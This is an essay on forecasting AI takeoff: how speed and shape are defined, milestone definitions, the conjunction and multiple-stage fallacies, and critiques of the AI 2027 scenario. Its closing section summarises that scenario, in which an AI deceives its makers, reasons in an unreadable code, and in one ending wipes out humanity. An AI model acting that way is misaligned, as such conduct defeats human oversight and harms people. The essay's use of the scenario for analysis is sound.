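# Safeguards against narrative bias in forecasts of AI takeoff

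## What a takeoff forecast predicts

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers have considered takeoffs lasting from minutes to centuries, and the length matters to anyone deciding how much to prepare in advance. Some writers offer forecasts, which attach a probability or a range to a statement about the future so that later events can confirm it or count against it. Others offer scenarios, which are connected accounts of one way the future could go and need not carry a probability. Scenarios are easier to read and remember, but they are subject to narrative bias, people's tendency to give a coherent, vivid story more probability than the evidence supports.

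Safeguards against narrative bias range from building explicit models to grading old predictions, but none of them works on a vague claim, and claims about takeoff are often vague. Two people can both say "fast takeoff" while having different events, starting points and measures of time in mind.

### Timeline, speed and shape

A timeline is a forecast of when a particular milestone will arrive, while takeoff speed is measured by the time from one milestone to the next. A long timeline can go with a fast takeoff, as when someone expects human-level AI in 2045 and something vastly superhuman a month later. Someone else may expect a short timeline and a slow takeoff, with human-level AI in 2028 followed by twenty years of gradual improvement.

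A forecast can also predict the shape of a takeoff, which the word "slow" has confused with its speed. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the use of "slow" to mean "smooth", since a smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than a jerky one. Its author weakly expects that it would.

The shape of a takeoff involves more than its smoothness. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) collected about a dozen usages of the term, which differ on such things as how sudden a takeoff is, how many developers are involved, and where it happens. The researcher Katja Grace measures the suddenness of a jump by the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expected a single system to outstrip the rest of the world, while the economist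 Robin Hanson expected many projects to advance more or less together. People called Hanson's view "slow takeoff", even though he thought AI could make the world economy double within months. A takeoff might also happen mostly inside a laboratory or spread through the economy as it goes, which is why Tobias Baumann proposed tracking the share of world economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems.

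Someone writing a scenario has to specify all of this to have a plot, but a forecaster can leave most of it open if they say which part their probability covers.

### Two measures of speed

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time a machine takes to go from roughly human level to what he calls strong superintelligence. He defines that endpoint as a level of intelligence vastly beyond the combined intellectual powers of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom chose this measure because people, including governments, could do more to respond over a decade than in an afternoon.

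In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used economic output instead. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and as fast otherwise. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas at 3 percent a year doubling takes about 23 years. The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts, because any one-year doubling sits inside a four-year period over which output also doubled.

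History provides a rough base rate for this test. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled within some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two candidates, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this base rate, a fast takeoff would be very unusual, but a few prehistoric estimates are weak evidence about a new technology.

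The same takeoff can be fast by Bostrom's measure and slow by Christiano's. Suppose that AI systems with large gaps in their abilities spread through offices and factories from 2030, and world output grows by 19 percent a year, doubling by 2034. In 2035 a single system matches people across the board for the first time, and within three days its successors exceed the combined abilities of humanity. Output doubles again during 2036. This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's measure, which is the three days between those two levels of ability, but slow by Christiano's, because output completed a four-year doubling before any one-year doubling began.

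Slow technological development can also produce a sudden break in output figures. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an AI sector that grows steadily from a tiny base. The sector hardly affects total output for years, then suddenly overtakes the rest of the economy.

A disagreement about what happens before AI becomes very powerful also underlies the two measures. Christiano argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first, and that the worse version will already transform the economy. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky rejected the second claim. He argued that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the effect, just as chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have built nothing comparable to what humans have. He also argued that regulation would keep many capable systems out of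 use. He expected economic growth to stay near 5 percent a year until AI abruptly killed everyone. Christiano's test would class that future as fast, but only after it was too late for the classification to be useful.

Output has a clear advantage because statisticians already measure it. Elapsed time depends on dating "human level", and Baumann seems right to object to such thresholds, because AI will probably pass people in some fields long before others and there may be no agreed day to count from. Barnett adds an outcome that neither label fits well. World output might never double in a single year, even after advanced AI arrives, and he calls this "no takeoff".

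### The research feedback loop

Most arguments for a quick takeoff rest on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI speeds up research further. Bostrom's version, as quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), begins when "an early version of the AI could design an improved version of itself".

A loop of this kind can exist but have little effect. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, uses Google as an example. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spent half a percent of their working hours on searches, they would save 0.05 percent of their working time, and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast as the last. An explosion requires the AI's own contribution to become large. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point after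 which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, breaks the loop into parts in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model, AI first takes over coding, which lets a company set up experiments faster. The company then runs short of computing power for those experiments, and further gains in coding help less and less. From then on, progress depends on research taste, meaning skill in choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. As the AI's taste improves, each experiment yields more, but new ideas also get harder to find, so each further gain in ability takes more research effort. If the first effect is stronger, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before. Otherwise, progress slows until the company obtains more computing power. The group's simulations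 include both outcomes.

The limit on computing power also explains why uplift is a poor guide to the overall pace. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of researchers or engineers. Engineers who get twice as much done do not double the rate of progress, because their experiments still have to wait for the same machines.

### Milestones along the way

The AI Futures Project marks out the path with milestones, and other forecasters have taken up several of them.

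| Milestone | When it arrives |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
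| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

AC and SAR are both defined by a choice that no company is likely to face in practice, so someone will have to judge from indirect signs whether either has arrived. The wording of AC's definition has also changed. In December 2025, the group described AC as AI that replaces a project's entire coding staff. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defined it by the choice between engineers and AI. A company might prefer the AI well before the AI could do every engineer's job, so AC may arrive earlier under the later wording.

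Forecasters also define the end point differently. The AI Futures Project requires a superintelligence to exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. This is a much lower bar than Bostrom's, which is set against all of humanity combined. The project also starts measuring earlier, at AC, when AI may still be worse than people at much besides coding. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, gave a 30 percent chance that the step from AC to superintelligence would take less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three. Comparing these forecasts of takeoff speed with one on Bostrom's scale requires adjusting for the different start and end points.

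The best-known measure of progress towards AC is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes time horizons for software tasks. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50 percent time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning that the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. A model's 80 percent horizon is shorter because it reaches the higher success rate only on easier tasks, so a time horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

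It is hard to say what horizon would amount to an Automated Coder (AC). Daniel Kokotajlo had required an 80 percent horizon of three years, but in the April update he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also estimated that horizons were doubling every four months. At that rate, cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by a little over six months, even with no new measurements. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead later conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, because they are less uncertain about what level of uplift would correspond to AC.

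### How much the target matters

Even careful forecasters can misunderstand each other if they don't state what they are predicting. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people may mean by a timeline, including the first system with a given capability, some effect in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

A survey shows how far apart such targets can lie. Katja Grace and colleagues polled AI researchers in 2023. As Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour it was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so one might expect the two dates to fall close together, yet they are 69 years apart. For comparison, the task-based median had moved by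 13 years since the previous survey in 2022, and commentators treated that as a large shift. A change in the question made about five times as much difference as a year of rapid progress. (Even with the definition held fixed, the way of asking can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.)

Sarma and colleagues, in a review published by the policy research organisation RAND, are not quite consistent about the 2047 milestone. They describe it in their summary as machines outperforming humans at every task, but in a later chapter as machines carrying out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The later wording comes from an older survey and is a much lower standard.

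A takeoff forecast is clearer if it separates three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, then enters widely used products and workflows, and finally affects productivity, labour markets or national security. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. But software spreads faster, as with ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

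### Likeliest year, median and condition

Even when the target is fixed, a single date can mislead because it can represent different features of the same forecast. The example below is a hypothetical forecast for some milestone, made at the end of 2026.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 12% | 30% |
| 2029 | 9% | 39% |
| 2030 | 7% | 46% |
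| 2031 | 6% | 52% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 14% | 66% |
| 2036 to 2045 | 15% | 81% |
| After 2045, or never | 19% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50 percent, is 2031. Someone who sets a story in 2027 has picked the most likely year, but the forecast still gives an 82 percent chance that the milestone will not arrive that year. The forecast has no average date because it includes a chance that the milestone never arrives.

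Real forecasts are skewed the same way. In August 2026 Lifland gave AC a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50 percent chance by January 2030 and a 90 percent chance by October 2070. His tenth percentile is less than three years before his median, and his ninetieth is about forty years after it. In a distribution skewed like this, the most likely year usually comes before the median.

Many takeoff forecasts also carry a condition. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted in November that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Readers easily overlook such a condition, and it can change the answer. A forecaster might give SAR a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10 percent chance if somebody does, and think a slowdown 30 percent likely. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3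 × 0.1, or 45 percent, which means SAR would probably not arrive in 2027. If a slowdown does happen, the conditional forecast no longer applies, and its author gets neither credit nor blame.

A forecast's conditions need exact wording as much as its milestones do. The group's August forecasts assumed that AI development would go as fast as is technically feasible. Several weeks of extra safety testing would violate that condition, but hardly anyone would call that a substantial deliberate slowdown.

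### Stating a question that a judge can settle

Sarma and colleagues point out that prediction platforms must write verifiable criteria, which narrow the target and make it easier to reach. The platforms' dates are therefore probably earlier than those from surveys that use broader definitions. Forecasters should keep the narrow question but treat its date as a forecast of the narrow target only.

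"Will takeoff be fast?" gives a judge nothing to work with. A usable replacement might run: "If AC arrives before 2031, and no government orders a halt to frontier training in the following year, will any company have TED-AI within twelve months of AC, in the opinion of a panel of five evaluators chosen in advance?" It leaves plenty to argue about, but the panel would know what it had to decide. Before putting a probability on a question like this, a forecaster should:

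- name the milestones that start and end the interval, and copy out their definitions in full, with the date of the version;
- say whether the capability must exist inside a company, be in wide use, or show up in economic statistics;
- put a number on every threshold, including the success rate of a time horizon or the output series that has to double;
- give a closing date, and say what happens if the first milestone never arrives;
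- write out any condition, with examples of events that would and would not breach it;
- choose who will judge and on what evidence, and decide beforehand what the judge should do if a developer keeps its results secret.

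## Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

Once a forecaster has a question that a judge can settle, a natural way to start estimating the probability is to imagine how the event could happen. But imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Adding detail can have the same effect, even though each detail is one more thing that could be false.

### The conjunction fallacy

The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance that one of them happens, because whenever both happen, that one happens too. People who judge the pair more probable commit the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* with a character called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely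 to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85 percent chose the second answer.

The psychologists proposed that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so adding feminism to the statement makes it fit her better. When the psychologists dropped the character sketch and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

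A causal link can make a detailed story seem more likely, just as a resemblance can. Causal links matter more for forecasts, because each event in a scenario is supposed to lead to the next. In another experiment, 58 percent of students thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the psychologists changed the question so that the man over 55 was a different, unrelated person, the error rate fell to 29 percent. This suggests that the link between age and heart attacks had caused much of the error.

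In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The estimates were averaged using geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers. The average was 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The combination was rated more than three times as likely as the suspension, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

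The other comparisons showed smaller gaps. Forecasters gave a probability of 0.22 percent to a 30 percent drop in American oil consumption, and 0.36 percent to the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Students gave a probability of 2.2 percent to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people, and 3.1 percent to such a flood caused by a California earthquake.

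Tversky and Kahneman suspected that when people estimate the probability of two events together, they are swayed by an easier question, which is how likely the second event would be if the first happened. A break in relations would be quite likely if Russia did invade Poland, and this may lead people to overestimate the probability of both. Readers of a takeoff story could easily make the same mistake. They may agree that superintelligence would follow soon after AI automated research, and then give too much probability to a future in which both happen.

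A story can also give readers a good reason to change their minds. An analyst who had never considered an invasion of Poland may have been right to raise their estimate of a diplomatic break after reading about one. But they would then have to rate the break alone at least as likely as the invasion and the break together. The experiment shows that the two groups' answers are inconsistent with each other, but not which group was nearer the truth.

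Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but misleading as the main way to estimate probability. Besides the conjunction fallacy, they pointed to a bias in favour of scenarios in which plans succeed. Success makes a good story because it follows from a series of likely steps, whereas a plan can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. A story in which a research feedback loop runs smoothly to superintelligence has the same advantage over one in which the loop stalls for one of many possible reasons.

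### Imagining an outcome

Researchers already knew that people who explain a hypothetical event come to think it more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining the event was enough. In his first experiment, conducted with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election, students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated Carter's chances higher than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

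Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found a similar effect on people's expectations about their own lives. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Wishful thinking might explain the result for the contest but not for the arrest. The exercise also influenced people's behaviour afterwards. If a few minutes of imagining can do this, someone who writes a takeoff scenario, perhaps over months, is probably more exposed to the effect than any reader.

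Some futures are also easier to imagine because they appear so often in fiction. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom calls the resulting tendency to overestimate the probability of scenarios that would make a good film or novel "good-story bias". He observes that films rarely show humanity going extinct without warning, although this may be much more probable than human heroes fighting off an army of robots. He advises giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

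Bostrom offers this as a supposition and reports no experiment that tests it. It is also hard to say which takeoff forecasts the bias counts against, because neither fifteen years of uneven progress, held up by electricity shortages, nor a takeoff too fast for the characters to act would make a good thriller. Bostrom thought that correcting for the bias might raise the total probability of existential catastrophe, so the bias is not a general reason to dismiss warnings about AI.

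### Splitting an event into parts

The way a question divides up the possibilities affects the answer too. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Their formula for the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is:

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

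Here s stands for support, the strength of the evidence a person finds for a description. Splitting a description into specific possibilities, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to increase its support because it reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten or makes them pay more attention to ones they already knew.

Suppose someone finds 3 units of support each for "a fast takeoff" and "anything else". They will judge a fast takeoff 50 percent likely. A colleague then splits "anything else" into a shortage of computing power, a government halt, a lack of new ideas and all other causes, and the support for these adds up to 6. The judged probability of a fast takeoff falls to 3/9, or 33 percent, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Splitting "a fast takeoff" into specific scenarios instead would have raised it.

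Doctors are susceptible to this effect even in their own field. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors divided 100 percent probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named three other diagnoses. "None of the above" got an average of 50 percent on the short list, but on the long list the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together got 69 percent. The probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31 percent to 16 percent.

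The same researchers asked 52 doctors in Tel Aviv about a man who had had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of only one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live between one and ten years, or live longer than that. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the average estimates of 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent added up to 164 percent. The excess disappeared when medical students were given only two possible outcomes. Some estimated the chance that the man would survive his stay in hospital and others the chance that he would die there, and the two averages added up to 99 percent. The excess seems to arise when a person compares one specific outcome with several others lumped together.

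Unpacking can also change decisions. When the case notes for a patient with fever and a headache named five possible diagnoses, 32 percent of students ordered a brain scan, compared with 20 percent when the notes named only sinusitis. Karmarkar (2022) lists similar biases in judgements about financial audits, product failures and trial verdicts.

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of specificity. A forecast that sets a long account of a fast takeoff against the phrase "or progress slows down" does not follow this advice. Forecasters can correct the imbalance by writing out rival scenarios in equal detail.

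Unpacking can also lower an event's judged probability or leave it almost unchanged. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 students questions such as how likely it was that a cheerful eight-year-old hated some types of pets. The average answer to questions of this kind was 56.2 percent. It fell to 44.6 percent when the questions named an untypical example ("horses or some other types of pets"), and barely changed, at 57.3 percent, when they named a typical one, such as tarantulas.

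These results contradict support theory's claim that unpacking can't lower a judged probability, and they count against any simple rule that more detail makes a story more believable. A detail that seems out of place can make a story less convincing. But this is unlikely to protect readers of scenarios, because a competent author will leave such details out.

### Wording that reduces the error

Critics of the Linda experiment have argued that people may have read "bank teller", next to "bank teller and feminist", as meaning a bank teller who is not a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman reworded the statement as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 percent still rated the conjunction as more likely. When they asked which statement people would rather bet on, 56 percent chose the conjunction. This objection doesn't apply to the Istanbul result. As Yudkowsky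 points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion".

Asking for counts instead of percentages helps more. In a version of the heart-attack question, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how common heart attacks were among men in a health survey, and how common it was to be over 55 and have had one. Students were much less likely to give the conjunction the higher number when asked for counts than when asked for percentages.

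| Form of the question | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages of the men surveyed | 65% |
| Percentages, with an estimate of the share over 55 first | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, with an estimate of the number over 55 first | 11% |

Counting seems to make it easier to see that one group of men is part of the other. In 1999, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked people how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. The error disappeared when the same people answered both questions. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about what this meant, so they ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) narrowed the dispute but did not end it.

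Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) repeated the work with 1,032 people. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry for *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* The error appeared for Linda but not for a second character called James, and ambiguous wording did not explain the error.

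Counting imagined futures is therefore worth doing, though it won't prevent every error. A takeoff forecaster could imagine 100 futures in which the Automated Coder (AC) arrives before 2031, then estimate how many have superintelligence within two years of AC. The forecaster could then estimate in how many of the 100 a government takes over the leading company and superintelligence follows, still within two years of AC. The second number can't be larger than the first, and writing them side by side makes that mistake easy to spot.

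### From the laboratory to AI forecasters

None of these experiments asked about AI, but knowing a subject well does not seem to prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, and an average of 91 percent ranked a pair of symptoms above the less likely symptom alone. AI forecasters get less feedback than doctors, who see what happens to their patients, because no one has yet watched a takeoff from start to finish.

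Training in statistics sometimes helps. Only 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error with Linda when they rated the two statements directly. When people saw just one of the statements, those with advanced training did no better than beginners. Readers of a published scenario likewise see only the detailed version. The scenario's author can compare it with a plainer version, and many AI forecasters know about the conjunction fallacy and will think to do so.

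The size of the error is much harder to carry over to takeoff forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce mistakes and said that the results did not show how common such mistakes are. The Istanbul forecasters were also giving probabilities of well under one percent, on a questionnaire, whereas someone forecasting takeoff may work for months on probabilities of 20 or 60 percent. It is better to work out how much the details of a particular story lower its probability than to divide every detailed takeoff forecast by three.

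### What six steps cost

Suppose a story has six steps, each 80 percent likely. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six happen is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. A reader who found every step convincing might easily think the whole story was 80 percent likely.

Steps in a story are rarely independent. If the first of six steps is 95 percent likely, and each step makes the next one 95 percent likely, the whole story has a probability of 0.95⁶, or 74 percent. Part of this increase comes from making the first step more likely. If the first step stays at 80 percent, the probability is 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or 62 percent.

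In that last case, every step can still have an overall probability of 80 percent, as long as each later step is 20 percent likely when the one before it fails (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8). So a forecaster who calls each of six steps 80 percent likely might be committed to 26 percent for the whole story or to 62 percent, depending on how the steps are related. The steps in a takeoff story probably depend on one another a good deal, because a fact such as how much AI can discover with limited computing power will affect several of them at once.

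### The multiple-stage fallacy

People who have learned to distrust detailed stories may make the opposite mistake, which Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who commits it divides an event into stages, gives each a probability, multiplies the probabilities and gets a number that is far too small.

His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, reasoning that he had to pass six stages and had at best a 50 percent chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him about a 75 percent chance. Trump won the nomination.

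Yudkowsky accepts that a low probability may have been reasonable in 2015, but he objects to the figures for the last two stages. If a candidate had survived the first four, that would have shown that Silver's picture of the race was wrong, and Silver should have allowed for this in the later probabilities. Even people who know they need conditional probabilities find this hard, because they change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

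Yudkowsky gives two further reasons why the answer tends to be too low. First, people overlook other routes to the same result, so they treat optional stages as necessary. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fuller version of the argument, notes that Trump won so many delegates in Silver's fifth stage that the convention fight in the sixth never happened. Second, people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who says 80 percent for each of six stages when the right figure is 90 gets 26 percent instead of 53, and a sceptic can lower the result further by adding stages.

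Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way at all, which goes too far. Multiplying the probability of each stage, given the stages before it, follows a law of probability, and the result is correct if the inputs are. His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chances that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. In a reply also called *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Kaufman said that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes because one was much more likely than the rest. Another participant in the discussion recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. That is one person's recollection, but it makes it hard to believe that the method is hopeless.

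Listing more routes to an outcome can also inflate its estimated probability. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this error as the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. If an outcome has ten independent routes and each is 2 percent likely, the chance of at least one happening is 18 percent. Someone who overestimates each route at a modest-sounding 7 percent will get 52 percent.

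### Taking a story apart

A forecaster can guard against both mistakes by working through a story in this order:

1. Write down a direct estimate of the conclusion, before reading or writing the story if possible.
2. List the story's separate claims.
3. Mark the claims that the conclusion needs, and set the others aside.
4. Estimate each needed claim on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true, and consider what else would probably be true in that world.
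5. List other routes to the same conclusion, and estimate the chance that one of them works if the story's own route fails.

In a made-up story, a company reaches AC in 2029 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) ten months later. The forecasting question is whether any company will have TED-AI within a year of AC, if AC arrives before 2031. The probabilities below are also made up.

| Claim in the story | Does the conclusion need it? | Probability, given the needed claims above it |
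|---|---|---|
| AC arrives in spring 2029 | No, any date before 2031 will do | |
| Spies steal the company's best model | No | |
| The company gives most of its computing power to research run by AI | Yes | 80% |
| AI becomes better than the best people at choosing experiments | Yes | 50% |
| Limited computing power does not hold up the research for long | Yes | 60% |
| The resulting AI also beats experts in fields far from AI research | Yes | 70% |

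The probabilities of the four needed claims multiply to about 17 percent. Suppose that in the remaining 83 percent of cases there is an 8 percent chance that some company reaches the same outcome another way, perhaps with a new training method that needs fewer experiments. That adds nearly 7 points, for a total of about 23 percent. If the forecaster's direct estimate was 50 percent, the two numbers can't both be right. The forecaster may have missed a route or set the later probabilities too low, or the story may have made the outcome seem more likely than it is.

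## AI 2027, AI 2040 and the objections to vivid scenarios

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, the best-known story of AI takeoff. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in their 80,000 Hours Podcast episode with Kokotajlo. The story is detailed and dramatic, and humanity dies out in one of its endings, so critics soon asked how much of its persuasiveness came from storytelling rather than evidence.

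### The story and how its authors wrote it

*AI 2027* opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that do ordinary errands badly but are beginning to change programming. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds the largest data centres in the world and trains Agent-1 with 200 times as much computation as GPT-4. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. Each model helps to build the next. Agent-2, in January 2027, is trained continuously. Agent-3, a few months later, reasons in a dense internal code instead of readable text. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing AI research at about 50 times human speed, and in 2028 Agent-5 far surpasses human geniuses in every field.

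AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps developing its AI, and by 2035 humanity is gone. Creatures bred to resemble people sit in offices and approve of the AI's work. In the "slowdown" ending, people regain control of the AI, but a few of them gain enormous and permanent power.

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until it reached an ending. Its authors then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, and that they added the slowdown ending afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Its published supplements give the research behind the main assumptions.

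AI 2027 gives predictive accuracy as its goal and says that its scenario is not a recommendation. But Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text in a more engaging style.

### A story without probabilities

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Gary Marcus called AI 2027 effective fiction but weak forecasting. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, shares its authors' wish to slow the race between companies. He objects that AI 2027 describes one future at length, gives no probability for it and hardly analyses any other. He compares its effect on readers to that of the Linda problem, in which people judge a detailed description more likely than a broader one that includes it.

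He also lists storytelling techniques. The story cuts to the president receiving a briefing on Agent-3 when it should explain how someone built it. The language starts out neutral and becomes emotional, and charts and citations make the story look like science.

AI 2027 gives probabilities in a supplement on when AI would reach superhuman coding. Marcus found the supplement thoughtful, though too reliant on METR's measurements of time horizons. All three of the supplement's forecasts allowed for dates much later than 2027, even beyond 2050, and only one gave superhuman coding an even chance of arriving by 2027. This strengthens Marcus's complaint, because the story leaves out a wide range of dates that its writers already had. The supplement also covers only one of the events the scenario depends on. It gives no probability that Agent-4 would deceive its makers, or that a president would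 let the race continue.

### Eight long shots

Marcus also objects that the scenario depends on too many things happening as described. In his example, it needs eight independent developments, each with a 5 percent chance. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion, which he considers far lower than his chance of being hit by an asteroid.

Marcus's calculation is a nearly pure example of the multiple-stage fallacy. The result depends on the 5 percent he assigns to each development, which he calls generous but doesn't derive from anything. At 80 percent each, the product would be about 17 percent, more than four billion times as large. He also multiplies the probabilities as if the developments were independent, which they aren't. And he says that if one development comes late, the rest of the story moves back, but his multiplication counts that delay as a failure.

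His tiny number may be about right for the chance that the world follows *AI 2027* to the month. It is very weak evidence about whether superintelligence will follow soon after AI automates AI research, because that could happen with only some of the eight developments and on different dates.

OpenBrain's lead is an assumption that could be wrong without invalidating the rest of the story. In a discussion of *AGI: Probably Not 2027*, another sceptical essay, one reader was struck by the assumption that any American company would soon pull so far ahead of the others. A member of the *AI 2027* team partly conceded the point in the LessWrong discussion of Max Harms's essay *Thoughts on AI 2027*. They had come to see the race as closer than they had realised, though they still thought a lead of a couple of months could reappear within a few years. A close race would change the politics of the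 story a good deal, but wouldn't obviously slow the takeoff.

### A path with no surprises

Harms himself objects that the story is "unrealistically smooth". In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published, he expects the real path to include wild turns, such as a war over Taiwan, a major terrorist attack or a burst of ill-judged regulation. Some surprises could speed AI up, but he thinks others could slow it down by much more.

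The authors could not easily have fixed this, because any particular surprise they added would probably not happen, so it would make the story more lifelike but less likely. The likeliest single story therefore has no great surprises and reaches the loss of human control at the end of 2027, while Harms puts the median outcome around 2030 or 2031.

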